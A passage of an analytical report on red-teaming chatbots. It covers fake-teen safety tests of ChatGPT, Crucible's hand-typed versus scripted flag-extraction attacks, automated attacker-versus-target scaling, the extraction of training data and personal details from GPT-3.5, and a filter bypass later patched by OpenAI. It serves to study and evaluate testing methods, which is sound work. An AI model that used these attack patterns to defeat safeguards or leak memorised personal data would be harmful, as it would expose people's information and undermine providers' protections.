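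The rate in ordinary use is the right measure of how common a problem is. A regulator needs it to decide whether chatbots deserve more attention than, say, social media, and a company needs it to see whether a redesign has reduced total harm. It is also relevant to a parent who wants to know what a typical evening with ChatGPT involves. The Center's tests cannot provide this rate, so Ahmed went too far when he wrote that safety systems "fail at scale", if he meant that large numbers of teenagers were receiving such answers.

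The rate among vulnerable users is more useful for judging a safeguard. Most conversations never test the safeguard, and counting them as successes would make even an ineffective one look reliable. OpenAI's published rules, which the Center cites, prohibit its models from encouraging or enabling self-harm. Conversations in which self-harm comes up, however few, show whether a model follows that rule.

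There is also some evidence about real teenagers' use of chatbots. *Fake Friend* cites a poll in which 72% of American teenagers said they had used an AI companion, a term that included general chatbots such as ChatGPT. The poll shows that many teenagers talk to chatbots, but not how many ask about suicide. According to MEXC, Ahmed also pointed to a school stabbing in Finland in which a 16-year-old had reportedly spent months using a chatbot to prepare a manifesto and a plan. A single case doesn't show how common such use is.

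Outsiders cannot calculate how often a chatbot gives minors harmful responses, either in ordinary use or among vulnerable users. For ordinary use, they would need to know how many responses the company sends to minors and how many of those are harmful. For vulnerable users, they would also need to know which users are vulnerable, and the main evidence for that is in private conversations. Samples of real conversations, like those in the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI, could help, but outsiders can get them only with the company's cooperation or a court order.

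Even the company would have trouble measuring how often minors receive harmful responses. The Center found that ChatGPT did not check ages when users signed up, so a 13-year-old who claimed to be 20 would be missing from any statistic about minors. Children who lie about their age to avoid restrictions may also be more likely to make risky requests. The company would also have to rely on software to find the harmful responses, so a very low percentage may only mean that the software misses most of them.

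The Center wants the law to require companies to report regularly on harmful prompts and safety failures, with audits by independent experts. Such a report could settle the dispute over denominators only if it gave both the number of risky conversations and the total, and showed how the failures were spread among users. An auditor could then check a random sample of the conversations that the software had marked as safe.

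### Who is deceived when the teenager is fake

No responsible researcher would ask a suicidal 13-year-old to test whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice. The obvious alternative is for an adult to use a false date of birth, but adults may write more clearly than teenagers or describe their problems more bluntly. If a provider estimates users' ages from their writing, the chatbot might also respond to the tester as it would to an adult.

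Researchers who deceive human volunteers usually explain the deception to them afterwards. A chatbot needs no such explanation, but the company that runs it has accepted a false date of birth and now holds the records of a fictional depressed child. Three such accounts do very little damage, but thousands could distort the company's own figures on children in distress. The Center switched off the setting that lets OpenAI use conversations to improve its models, to keep its test conversations out of the training data.

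The ethics change if people read the conversations. According to the Center's summary of its violence study, reproduced in beSpacific's *Killer Apps*, OpenAI staff had flagged an account belonging to the suspect in a Canadian school shooting months before the attack. The company banned the account but did not tell the police. So staff at AI companies do see some alarming conversations. If one of them reads a convincing fake, they may find it upsetting, and will spend time on it that could have gone to a real child.

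Testers may never learn whether anyone at the company reviewed their conversations. During the manual stage of *Fake Friend*, ChatGPT marked some messages as possible breaches of its rules, but OpenAI took no action against the accounts. The Center could not tell from this whether a reviewer had read the conversations and decided not to act or whether nobody had looked.

It is safer to assume that staff might read the conversations. Testers can run only as many as they need and give the provider a list of their accounts when they finish, so that staff can close any open cases. If a person joins the conversation or offers to send help, the tester should admit at once that the teenager is invented. This may ruin the test, but the person's intervention is still worth recording as a result.

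Posing as an attacker calls for more care than posing as a victim, because the targets may be real. The boys in *Killer Apps* were fictional, but one scenario asked for a map of a named high school, and NDTV reported that the researchers also asked about Senator Ted Cruz. Since the shooting in Canada, companies have had good reason to report such conversations to the police, and a report could lead to a school lockdown or a search of somebody's home. Testers could invent schools and politicians, but the test would be somewhat less realistic, because a chatbot has no map of an invented school. Testers who need real targets can leave a dated copy of the test plan with a lawyer or a university beforehand, so they can quickly prove to the police that no attack is planned.

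## Hand-typed and scripted attacks on the same challenges: the Crucible data

The Center for Countering Digital Hate tested ChatGPT's website by hand and OpenAI's API by script, so the two methods had different targets. A fair comparison would give both the same target. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) came closer in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* by using records from Crucible, a free website where people practise attacking AI systems. The researchers' employer, the security company Dreadnode, runs the site.

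In a typical Crucible challenge, a chatbot guards a secret piece of text called a flag, and the user tries to extract it. Users can type into a chat window or send messages from a program, for which the site supplies sample code. Between February 2024 and March 2025, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges. Most of the challenges ran on models that are now several generations old, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the solve rates are a poor guide to today's chatbots, though the comparison between hand-typed and scripted attacks may be a better one.

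Crucible also avoids two problems from the earlier cases. The site checks each flag automatically, so nobody has to judge whether an answer was harmful. And the operator invited the attacks, including the scripted ones, whereas the furniture shop never invited any.

Mulla and colleagues counted results by user-challenge pair, meaning everything one person tried on one challenge. Users solved 69.5% of the pairs they attempted with any automation and 47.6% of those they attempted entirely by hand. Within the automated group, they solved 76.9% of script-only pairs and 63.1% of hybrid pairs, in which the user had both manual and automated sessions.

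### How the researchers recognised a script

The researchers used the site's logs to infer how users had worked. They did not ask the users, because they doubted that the answers would be reliable. They first divided the logs into sessions, in each of which one user attacked one challenge without a break of more than five minutes. This gave them 19,823 sessions to classify.

The researchers used simple rules to label the clearest cases. A session counted as automated if it had more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 in any 60 seconds, and as manual if it had ten or fewer in total. These rules labelled 7,603 sessions, and the researchers read another 159 themselves.

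They then trained a classifier on the labelled sessions. It relied most on the number of requests, followed by the number of different network addresses they came from and the regularity of their timing. People stop to read and think, so their messages tend to arrive at less regular intervals than a script's. The classifier passed suspicious sessions to two AI models, Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o, which also read the messages.

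The two models often disagreed. GPT-4o labelled 881 sessions as automated and Claude 580, so Claude must have disagreed with at least 301 of GPT-4o's automated labels, or about a third. Mulla and colleagues say they combined the labels by majority rule, but also that one model's vote was enough to count a session as automated. That should have produced at least 881 automated sessions, but they report 868. The disagreement between the models matters more than the missing 13 sessions because it affects which sessions count as automated. The researchers accept that they probably labelled some manual sessions as automated.

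They may also have missed some scripts. A tester who slows her script out of courtesy, as Wang and colleagues did, also makes it look more like a person typing, so a provider that watches only for speed will not notice it.

### Two per cent or a hundred

Only 1.97% of the attempts on Crucible succeeded. But users could keep trying, and they eventually solved 48.79% of the user-challenge pairs. The same records give two further answers if one counts people or challenges:

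| What is counted | Successes | Total | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 4,214 | 214,271 | 1.97% |
| User-challenge pairs | 3,233 | 6,627 | 48.79% |
| Users who solved at least one challenge | 986 | 1,674 | 58.9% |
| Challenges that at least one user solved | 30 | 30 | 100% |

All four rates are accurate, and they differ for much the same reason as OpenAI's and GAO's accounts of the ChatGPT test do. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the term "attack success rate" adds to the confusion, because researchers usually use it for the share of *goals* that attackers achieved, however many attacks each goal took.

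The formula from the first section gives a rough idea of how repeated attempts turn a low rate into a high one. According to Mulla and colleagues, manual sessions averaged 8.0 attempts and automated sessions 472.5. If every attempt had an independent 1.97% chance of success, the results would be:

manual session: 1 − (1 − 0.0197)^8 ≈ 15%

automated session: 1 − (1 − 0.0197)^472 > 99.9%

The actual figures were 47.6% and 69.5%. Manual users did far better than the formula predicts, and users of automation did far worse.

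Part of the mismatch arises because attempts are counted per session and solve rates per pair. Users had about three sessions for each challenge they tried. Three manual sessions make 24 attempts, which raises the manual prediction to 38%.

The average of 472.5 attempts per automated session also looks wrong, because 868 sessions would then total about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice as many as the whole dataset contains. If the manual average is correct, manual sessions account for about 152,000 attempts, which leaves about 63,000 for the automated sessions, or 72 each. At 2.5 automated sessions per automated pair, that is about 180 attempts per pair. The corrected prediction is therefore a solve rate of 97%, still much higher than 69.5%.

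Most of the remaining gap probably arises because the challenges varied in difficulty. On the easiest, 28.14% of attempts succeeded, so eight attempts would give a 93% chance of solving it. On the hardest, the rate was 0.03%, and even 472 attempts would give only a 13% chance. People also stop once they solve a challenge, so failed attempts accumulate on the hard ones. The hardest challenge drew 55,201 attempts, about a quarter of the total, and excluding it would raise the overall success rate per attempt from 1.97% to about 2.6%.

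The attempts were not independent either. Mulla and colleagues describe one automated session that failed 613 times and succeeded on the 614th attempt. If each attempt had an independent 1.97% chance of success, only about one session in 200,000 would start with 613 failures.

### Does automation deserve the credit?

The difference between 69.5% and 47.6% is unlikely to be due to chance. The automated group contains 347 pairs, so its solve rate has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, or somewhat more because the same person can appear in several pairs. It is harder to tell whether the scripts caused the difference, because users chose their own methods. People who can write a script may also know more about how chatbots fail, and writing one takes some commitment.

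People who gave up early could account for a large part of the advantage. The rules class every short session as manual, so a visitor who sends three messages and leaves is recorded as a manual failure. The automated group has no equivalent casual visitors. If just under a third of the manual pairs came from people who gave up without solving anything, the manual rate would be 47.6% even if those who persisted by hand did as well as those who used scripts, who solved 69.5% of their challenges. The median user made only 18 attempts in total, so there were probably many casual visitors.

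The same rule can also understate automation's success, because a script that finds the flag within ten requests counts as a manual success. Mulla and colleagues argue that the consistent difference in performance between the two groups supports their classification. This argument is circular, because the number of requests helped define the groups and also affects the chance of success.

Differences in difficulty explain little of the gap between automated and manual solve rates. The researchers warn that people are more likely to write scripts for hard challenges. But the results for each challenge suggest that if manual users had tried the same mix of challenges as users of automation, they would have solved about 48%, almost unchanged from their actual rate. The automated rate was also higher on 25 of the 30 challenges, although on many of these only a handful of people used automation.

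On two of the challenges, the researchers classed 85% and 48% of users as automated, compared with about 5% overall, and recorded no manual solutions. These challenges may have practically required a script, or the classifier may have mistaken something about them for automation. Excluding them shrinks the gap on the same mix of challenges from about 21 points to about 17.

Whether hybrid pairs belong in the automated group is also debatable. If a user found the weakness by typing and then wrote a script to exploit it, automation gets credit for a discovery made by hand. But many people probably turned to scripts only after manual attempts had failed, so the hybrid group may contain an unusual number of difficult cases. That could explain why its solve rate was lower than the rate for scripts alone, so the difference is not evidence that adding manual work to a script makes it less effective.

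Even if automation caused some of the advantage, it may have helped mainly by repeating attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests that another team had used to compare specialised attack methods on one of Meta's Llama 2 models. The other team had reported a success rate of 31% when it sent each request once, without any special method. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each request 50 times, with the model set to give more varied replies, 83% succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 specialised methods had scored 88%. The two teams judged success in slightly different ways, but the gap is small enough to suggest that repetition can achieve much of what specialised methods do.

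Dreadnode has a commercial interest in AI security testing, so the claim of an "automation advantage" in its paper's title is worth checking. In the records, users who automated solved more challenges, but this does not establish that giving a script to a randomly chosen user would raise that person's solve rate by 22 points. Dreadnode could measure that effect by randomly assigning new users to one method or the other and giving them equal time.

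### Confusion over speed

Mulla and colleagues also report that manual solutions were about "5.2 times faster" than automated ones. But their median solving times are 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation, a ratio of 7.7. The paper also gives 5.2% as the share of users who used automation and, elsewhere, as the share of attacks that did. That percentage matches the share of user-challenge pairs that involved automation, 347 out of 6,627.

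Some of the comparisons for individual challenges are just as hard to follow. For one challenge, the text gives a typical time of 3.9 minutes by hand and 25.8 minutes by automation, while the table of averages gives 321.4 hours by hand and 0.6 hours by script. Both could be true, because the researchers measured the time from a user's first attempt to the solution, including breaks, and a few people who returned after several months could produce a huge average. For another challenge, the text reports a manual solving time of 167 minutes, but the table shows that nobody solved it by hand.

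The researchers advise caution about speed, because people rarely write a script for a challenge they can solve in five minutes. Quick solves therefore end up in the manual group, which is partly why manual work looks fast.

### Five hundred people against one program

In a later comparison, people did better than an automated attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses against attacks on AI models, using several kinds of automated attack and an online competition with more than 500 participants and a first prize of $8,000. In 29 scenarios, both the competitors and an automated search program tried to make a protected AI assistant carry out an action that its user had not requested. The program had a model write new attempts based on the results of earlier ones, with a limit of 800 queries.

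At least one competitor succeeded in every scenario, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. But there were many competitors, and the program ran only once per scenario. If 100 people each have an independent 5% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^100, or over 99%. Nasr and colleagues think the program would also have done much better with several runs, because its results varied a lot from run to run.

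Comparing the program with individuals gives a closer result. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. So one could conclude from the same competition that people are far better than automation, slightly better, or worse, depending on which people one chooses.

Nasr and colleagues explain in an appendix why they distrust comparisons of this kind. Competitors range from experts to beginners, and some submit the same thing repeatedly, perhaps with a script of their own, so an average over all submissions understates what a skilled attacker can do. A person may also think for half an hour before typing one message, while a program can send hundreds in that time. Comparing them by number of queries therefore favours the person, though comparing them by time may favour the program. The competitors also chose how much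 effort to put into each scenario, whereas the program followed the same procedure throughout.

The same objections apply to Crucible. A solve rate for "manual users" averages experts with visitors who left after three messages. If a company wants to know whether a determined attacker can get past its safeguards, the best tester's result is more relevant than the average. The average is more useful to a manager deciding whether to give ten ordinary employees a tool or more time.

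### Will people fall behind?

Human testers might become less useful as chatbots improve. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tried to forecast this by having AI models attack one another. They tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target with four automated methods that imitate human persuasion. More capable models were better attackers and usually harder targets. Attacks succeeded far less often once the target was more capable than the attacker.

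The researchers measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. They converted the scores to a scale on which differences near 0% and 100% count for more:

logit(s) = ln(s ÷ (1 − s))

capability gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

Their forecast uses the middle of the trends for the different targets:

logit(attack success rate) = 1.73 × capability gap − 0.79

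An attack counts as successful here if any of up to 25 attempts at the same harmful request works. Panfilov and colleagues assume that a human tester would score 89.8% on the exam. Against a target with the same score, the gap is zero and the formula gives a success rate of about 31%. The predicted rate is about 64% for a target that scores 80% and about 11% for one that scores 95%.

No human testers took part, so the forecast depends on how well exam scores represent a person's skill as an attacker. Among the AI attackers, success was more closely related to scores in subjects such as psychology than to scores in science and engineering, which gives some reason for doubt. A gifted manipulator might also do badly in an exam. The researchers acknowledge that people apply what they learn from one attack to the next, which the four automated methods do not fully capture. Four early Llama models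 resisted attacks much better than their scores predicted, so a target's exam score is not a reliable measure of its defences either.

The forecast also covers a short series of attempts by a single attacker. GAO's investigators could keep trying for hours, and they succeeded on all four platforms. Even with a low success rate in 25 attempts, someone who spends the day trying could succeed, and it is even more likely that one of 500 competitors would. The trend is a good reason to expect manual testing to become slower and more expensive, but it is weaker evidence that people will stop finding anything.

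### What each method finds

AI agents, which write and run their own code, have also tried Crucible's challenges. *AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025), another Dreadnode study, tested 12 models on 70 challenges, with ten tries at each for most models. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 43 challenges (61.4%) at least once but succeeded in only 46.9% of its runs, so the success rate for AI agents also depends on whether one counts challenges or runs.

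Agents took only minutes to solve many challenges that had taken people hours or days of calendar time. But every agent failed on one challenge that 99 of 444 people had solved and on another that 10 of 26 had solved. These were models from early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably close some of the gaps. The results still show why it is risky to rely on one kind of tester to decide that a chatbot is safe.

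People seem better than automated methods at thinking of new approaches. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among their search program's successful attempts. Panfilov and colleagues note that people have discovered several approaches that automated methods tend not to produce by themselves, and that these often work on many models. Mulla and colleagues describe a user who solved a Crucible challenge with the 12th message by presenting the request as something harmless.

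Automation is better at finding failures that appear only after many variations of the same approach. Few people would have typed the 614 messages in Mulla and colleagues' other example. Automated methods can also find strings of text too unnatural for a person to think of, although Panfilov and colleagues associate these mainly with attackers who have access to the model's internals. Outsiders testing a commercial chatbot seldom have that access.

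Crucible also confirms a correct flag immediately, so a script can detect its own success. The furniture shop's tester has almost the same benefit, since her software can search the replies for a price. GAO's investigators had no such check and needed specialists to judge whether a plan was viable. Automation's advantage on Crucible is therefore likely to shrink where success is difficult to recognise. A person reading the replies may also notice a failure that nobody was looking for, such as a chatbot insulting a customer, which a script that searches only for prices would miss.

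Companies already use software to widen the search. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on its models of that name, describes automated testing that complements human testers, with other Gemini models doing the attacking and the judging. It reports that this testing produces thousands of informative examples an hour in each area. At that speed, people can read only a small fraction of the output.

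A hybrid tool, tested in a small trial, was meant to address this by having software choose what the experts should read. *Beyond manual red teaming* (Clarke, 2026) is the vendor's own account of the trial, published on the website of Faculty, which developed the tool. Seven biology experts tested two AI models, once with the tool and once through an ordinary chat window, in an order that varied between experts. The tool wrote opening questions, held whole conversations with the model and scored them for risk. The experts could then pick out the worrying conversations and take over at any point.

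The experts generated hundreds of conversations with the tool. When they worked by hand, they had a median of five conversations per session, though some of these ran to 50 messages. They generally gave the models higher risk scores after using the tool, but not all the differences were statistically significant. The clearest increase was in their scores for how willing the models seemed to help with dangerous requests.

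That increase is hard to interpret. Someone who sees the worst of several hundred conversations will probably think a model is more willing to help than someone who has seen five will, even if it behaves the same in both sessions. The tool may have uncovered a real danger that five conversations would miss, or it may have made rare behaviour look common. The experts could have distinguished these possibilities by also scoring a random sample of the tool's conversations.

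They still preferred to work by hand when a line of questioning required creativity or fine judgement, and they had mixed feelings about the automatic scores. Clarke expects tools like this one to shift experts' time from holding conversations to interpreting them. For the furniture shop, the tool would run the 10,000 conversations overnight, and the tester would spend the morning on the strangest 20 and another 20 picked at random, continuing by hand any that looked promising.

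## Extracting training data from ChatGPT by automated querying

This large automated study also began with a single reply, a very strange one that Milad Nasr of Google DeepMind got from ChatGPT on 11 July 2023 while working on an unrelated paper. On 31 July, he and his colleagues discovered that long stretches of the text also appeared in the Pile, a public dataset for training language models, which meant that ChatGPT was reproducing passages from its training data.

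*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reported that $200 worth of automated queries to GPT-3.5 Turbo had recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data, some with people's contact details. A peer-reviewed version, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), puts the count at 27,171 passages for the same $200. The team sent its queries through the API, so the results describe the model rather than the ChatGPT website. OpenAI has since blocked the method, and GPT-3.5 Turbo is now several generations old.

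### How the team recognised training data

Language models memorise some of their training text. Companies train chatbot models further to behave like helpful assistants, which tends to hide the memorised text. Nasr and colleagues ran a standard memorisation test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompting it with random snippets from Wikipedia. Only 0.02% of the 50 million tokens it produced belonged to copied passages, compared with at least 0.85% for a related OpenAI model without the chat training.

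The kind of request Nasr had found by chance made the model drift out of its assistant style. Much of the resulting output was nonsense, but about 3% was copied from training data, 150 times as much as before. Running the standard test for longer would probably never have revealed this.

OpenAI does not publish its training data, so the team needed another way to tell copied text from invented text. They combined four public datasets into nine terabytes of web text and used software to search it for matches. They counted a passage as memorised only if at least 50 tokens in a row, or about 38 words, matched exactly. The researchers had found no accidental overlap of more than 25 tokens in a check on recent news articles, and they doubled that length to be safe.

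The software missed many outputs that were on the web. The researchers searched Google by hand for 494 outputs and found 150, but only 70 were in the nine terabytes of data that the software searched. The manual count was higher partly because it included near-matches.

Both checks can also confirm only text that is already public. If the model had reproduced a private document from its training data, the software would have classified the text as invented, so the method is least able to count the most damaging leaks.

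Several other researchers noticed the same odd behaviour in early August but, according to Nasr and colleagues, did not realise that the text was training data. Comparing the text with web data showed that it was, and this comparison required a large corpus more than a large number of queries.

### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

One copied passage proves that a model leaks. With thousands, researchers can start to estimate how much they have not yet seen.

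Suppose the furniture shop's chatbot sometimes recites old customer reviews. The tester collects 20 of these leaks and finds that some reviews have come up more than once:

| Times a review leaked | Number of reviews | Leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 6 | 6 |
| Twice | 4 | 8 |
| Three times | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 12 | 20 |

She has seen 12 different reviews and wants to know whether the next leak will be one of them. A method named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing gives an estimate:

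chance that the next leak is new ≈ items seen exactly once ÷ all leaks so far, including repeats

Here that is 6 ÷ 20, or 30%. This works because any of the 20 leaks could have arrived last. The last leak would have been new only if none of the other 19 matched it, which is true of the six reviews that leaked exactly once. If the tester continues to 100 leaks and only four reviews have appeared exactly once, the chance falls to 4%, and she has seen nearly everything the chatbot is likely to leak in response to her questions.

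Nasr and colleagues were far from that point. More than 93% of their distinct passages had appeared once, 4% twice and the remaining 3% or so more often. If the passages in the last group appeared three times each, every 100 distinct passages account for about 93 + 8 + 9 = 110 leaks. The chance that the next leak after $200 of queries would be new was then about 93 ÷ 110, or 85%.

The Good–Turing method assumes that every leak is an independent draw from the same source, so the tester has to keep using the same mix of questions, and the provider must not change the model or add a filter halfway through. The mix matters because some versions of the team's request produced over 100 times as much copied text as others. The estimate also covers only what that kind of request can extract.

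Nasr and colleagues estimated how many passages could be extracted in total without assuming that all were equally likely to leak. Ecologists often estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked fish they catch later. The basic version of this method assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch. The researchers rejected it because some texts come up far more often than others, so it would have underestimated the total.

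To turn the chance of a new leak into an estimated total, software simulates more leaks. In the furniture example, it would simulate a 21st leak with a 30% chance of being new. If that leak is new, seven reviews have now appeared once, and the chance that the next leak is new rises to 7 ÷ 21, or 33%. If it repeats a review that had appeared once, only five such reviews remain, and the chance drops to 5 ÷ 21, or 24%. The software updates the counts after each simulated leak and, at the end, totals the different reviews that have leaked.

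This procedure gave a minimum of 1.5 million distinct 50-token sequences for ChatGPT, but Nasr and colleagues advised against relying on the figure. They had tried the method on GPT-Neo 6B, an open model with public training data. It predicted about 3.6 million sequences from a billion tokens of output, but the team extracted over 30 million when they generated 500 times as much text. The prediction stabilized only after about 500 million examples, and they had well under a thousandth of that number from ChatGPT.

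They therefore made a second estimate, assuming that leaks from ChatGPT would level off in roughly the same way as leaks from GPT-Neo. This gave hundreds of millions of sequences, or about a gigabyte of text. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* (2023), their summary for general readers, gives only the gigabyte figure. The second estimate is over 100 times the first, and it depends on ChatGPT resembling GPT-Neo, though OpenAI has never described ChatGPT in detail. There is strong evidence that a great deal remained unseen, but the figure is little more than an educated guess.

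### The people in the passages

Each further query gave the researchers a little more information about the model but also risked exposing somebody's personal details. They used software and a language model to search 15,000 outputs for details such as phone numbers, addresses and birthdays, then checked whether each one appeared in their collection of web text. They confirmed personal information in 16.9% of the outputs, or about 2,500. The 2025 version of the paper counts only phone numbers and email addresses, and reports 1,455 of 15,309 outputs (9.5%).

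The number of people affected is unclear. The 2023 paper mentions "dozens of individuals", which is hard to reconcile with 2,500 outputs unless the same people appeared repeatedly or many of the details belonged to businesses.

Most of the burden in the earlier cases fell on the companies and the testers, but here it also fell on people who had no part in the test and probably never heard of it. The researchers could confirm only details that appeared in public datasets, which is one defence of the test. But someone who puts a phone number on a club's website does not expect a chatbot to repeat it, and taking the page down does not remove the number from a trained model. Justin Sherman, who runs a research and advisory firm, calls the "publicly available information" approach to training data "incredibly reductive and outdated" in *New Study Suggests ChatGPT Vulnerability with Potential Privacy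 Implications* (Iyer, 2023). The same objection applies to researchers who collect the data again.

In their ethics statement, Nasr and colleagues describe how they informed the models' developers. They do not mention informing the people whose details appeared in the outputs, or what they did with those outputs. Contacting everyone would have been difficult, and a message from a stranger to a leaked address could have caused more alarm than the leak.

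The researchers could have kept less of the data without sending fewer queries. The Good–Turing method depends only on whether two passages are the same, so software can reduce each passage to a short digital fingerprint and discard the text. It can likewise count phone numbers without anyone reading them. The researchers would still need to keep a small sample to check the software's work. They would also need to be careful about using a language model to look for sensitive details, because if another company runs the model, that company receives the details too.

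### Ninety days' notice

Nasr and colleagues sent OpenAI a draft of their paper on 30 August 2023 and published it 90 days later, on 28 November. This is coordinated disclosure, in which researchers tell a provider about a flaw and allow time for a fix before they publish. The team also sent early drafts to the makers of the open models in the study.

The 90 days began 50 days after Nasr first saw the odd output and 30 days after the team understood it. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* describes this as sharing the draft "quickly". A full draft gives a company more to work with than a brief warning, but other people had found the same behaviour in early August, and any of them could have worked out what the text was. A short note to OpenAI on 1 August would have given the company an extra month, and the team could have finished its measurements in the meantime.

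The researchers tested a live product mainly because other tests would not have found the problem. The standard test had made the model look safe, and they could not examine the version without chat training because OpenAI had not released it. Earlier extraction studies had also used research models, which were not trained to avoid reciting their data. The researchers argued that one has to test both the complete system and the model beneath it. Their results support this, although the researchers did not test the ChatGPT website itself.

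Most of the team worked at Google DeepMind, one of OpenAI's main competitors, so they had good reason to notify OpenAI and publish their methods. The 2025 version of the paper also covers Google's own Gemini 1.5 Pro. Queries costing $113 recovered text from 23 of its training documents, or about $5 per document. Gemini seems to leak much less training data than ChatGPT on these figures, but the researchers had discovered the method on ChatGPT, and another method might have worked better on Gemini.

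### OpenAI's filter

Breitenbach and Wood (2024), security researchers at Dropbox, explain in *Bye Bye Bye* that OpenAI had begun filtering out requests like those in the study by the time the study was published. In December 2023, 404 Media reported that ChatGPT now flagged such requests as violations of its terms of service and content policy. Neowin received a warning that its request "may violate" those rules, but found no explicit ban in the terms. Researchers testing the filter therefore had to send messages that ChatGPT flagged as possible violations.

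With the filter in place, a test described in Mondaq's *ChatGPT leaking data* still produced leaks in some cases that December. In January 2024, Breitenbach and Wood found that a small variation on the request got past the filter and also worked on GPT-4. They reported this to OpenAI on 24 January, and by 29 January the company had extended the filter.

Nasr and colleagues had predicted this kind of problem. They distinguish an exploit (a way of attacking a system) from the vulnerability that makes the attack possible. Here the exploit was an odd type of request, which OpenAI could block. The vulnerability was that the model had memorised a lot of text and could be made to stop responding in its assistant style. A filter on incoming messages does not change either.

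Removing the memorised text is much harder. The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to remove private data from its models "where feasible"* describes the company's position before the study. In Oman Observer's *How strangers got my email from ChatGPT*, an OpenAI spokesperson responded to a related study by saying the company trains its models to reject requests for private information about people. Such training would not have prevented the leaks in Nasr and colleagues' study, because the researchers never asked for anyone's information. OpenAI now says on its page *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* that it takes steps to reduce the processing of personal information in training.

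Commercial models have continued to leak training data. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that researchers recovered text from books in tests in August and September 2025. Such leaks also matter in copyright disputes. GPT-4.1 required many more attempts, 20 times as many in one example, and eventually refused to continue. These researchers also notified the providers and waited 90 days before publishing.

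### Would fewer queries have been enough?

It took very little evidence to prompt a fix in January 2024. Breitenbach and Wood's article supports its claim with only a few outputs, mainly an excerpt from a software manual and some verses from the Book of Genesis, neither of which exposed anyone's personal details. OpenAI confirmed the problem and changed its filter within five days. However, it already knew about this type of leak, and a few Bible verses might have been less persuasive the previous August.

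A first report would also have needed to show that personal details were at risk. At the 2025 version's rate of 9.5%, the chance that 50 independent outputs contain no phone number or email address is 0.905^50, or less than 1%. Fifty outputs would therefore almost certainly have been enough to show OpenAI the problem, while exposing about five sets of contact details.

Measuring how often personal information appears takes more outputs, but not 15,000. With 500, the 16.9% figure would have a margin of error of about 3.3 percentage points, and about 85 outputs would contain personal information. With 15,000, the margin falls to 0.6 points and the number of outputs containing it rises to about 2,500. The researchers collected 30 times as much personal information to make the estimate five to six times as precise. The real margins would be somewhat wider because outputs from the same version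 of the request resemble one another. Still, OpenAI or a regulator would probably make the same decisions at 14% or 20% as at 17%.

Even the full study was too small to estimate reliably how much text ChatGPT had memorised, though it collected far more data than OpenAI needed for a filter. On GPT-Neo, the method's estimate stabilised at about 500 million examples. To collect that many from ChatGPT at the same yield, the team would have had to spend more than $200,000 and would have gathered vastly more personal information.

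It is still reasonable to argue for collecting more, because a company may not fix the underlying problem unless someone shows that it is large. Adding a filter takes days, but cleaning the training data or retraining a model is expensive. However, the most convincing evidence of the problem's size was the small share of repeats, which would have been visible well before the full $200 was spent.

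The 2025 version includes a test that exposed far fewer contact details. The researchers used OpenAI's paid customisation service to train GPT-3.5 further on 1,000 public documents, which cost about $3 and weakened its chat training. Of 1,000 responses from the customised model, 10.2% contained memorised text, and the researchers' software found no phone numbers or email addresses in them. This test cannot replace one on the public model, because customisation alters the model, but it is a much less invasive way to show that the memorised text is still there.

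OpenAI could also have made the larger estimate itself, because it can compare outputs with the actual training data, including any private documents that outsiders cannot recognise. Nasr and colleagues could have stopped after a few hundred outputs, reported the leak, and asked to run the rest of the study on OpenAI's own systems and receive only the counts. OpenAI might have refused, but it later gave the team access to GPT-4's customisation service and free credits for the research.

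## The New York Times, OpenAI and the number of attempts behind an example

A month after Nasr and colleagues published their study of leaked training data, The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copying its articles. Exhibit J to the complaint of 27 December 2023 gave 100 examples in which GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, produced several paragraphs of Times journalism. Metz reported in *OpenAI accuses New York Times of ‘not telling the full story’* (2024) that OpenAI called such copying a "rare bug".

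In February 2024, OpenAI (2024) asked the court to dismiss parts of the case. It claimed the newspaper had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products" and had needed "tens of thousands of attempts" to get its examples. It also said the tester had used deceptive prompts, broken terms of use that forbid extracting data, and fed the model portions of the articles.

A lawyer for the Times replied that OpenAI "bizarrely mischaracterizes" the testing as hacking. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times ‘Hacked’ ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024) also noted that OpenAI had not accused the newspaper of breaking any anti-hacking law. In its formal response on 11 March, the Times called the accusation "as irrelevant as it is false", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times replies to OpenAI’s motion to dismiss in testy exchange* (2024). The Times said it had simply prompted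 GPT-4 with the first few words or sentences of its articles.

The New York Times and OpenAI therefore largely agree on what the tester typed. "Hacking" is a strange word for sending text to a product that accepts text, even if the terms of use forbade it. The number of attempts is the more interesting part of OpenAI's complaint, and press reports of the newspaper's reply don't include a count from the newspaper.

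The court does not seem to have ruled on either point. OpenAI's motion made four legal arguments, including one about the time limit for suing, and none depended on how the tester had worked. OpenAI's running account of the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, lists several rulings in the company's favour but none on hacking. In March 2026, OpenAI was still asking for the prompts and outputs behind Exhibit J and for permission to question the newspaper's consultant, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026).

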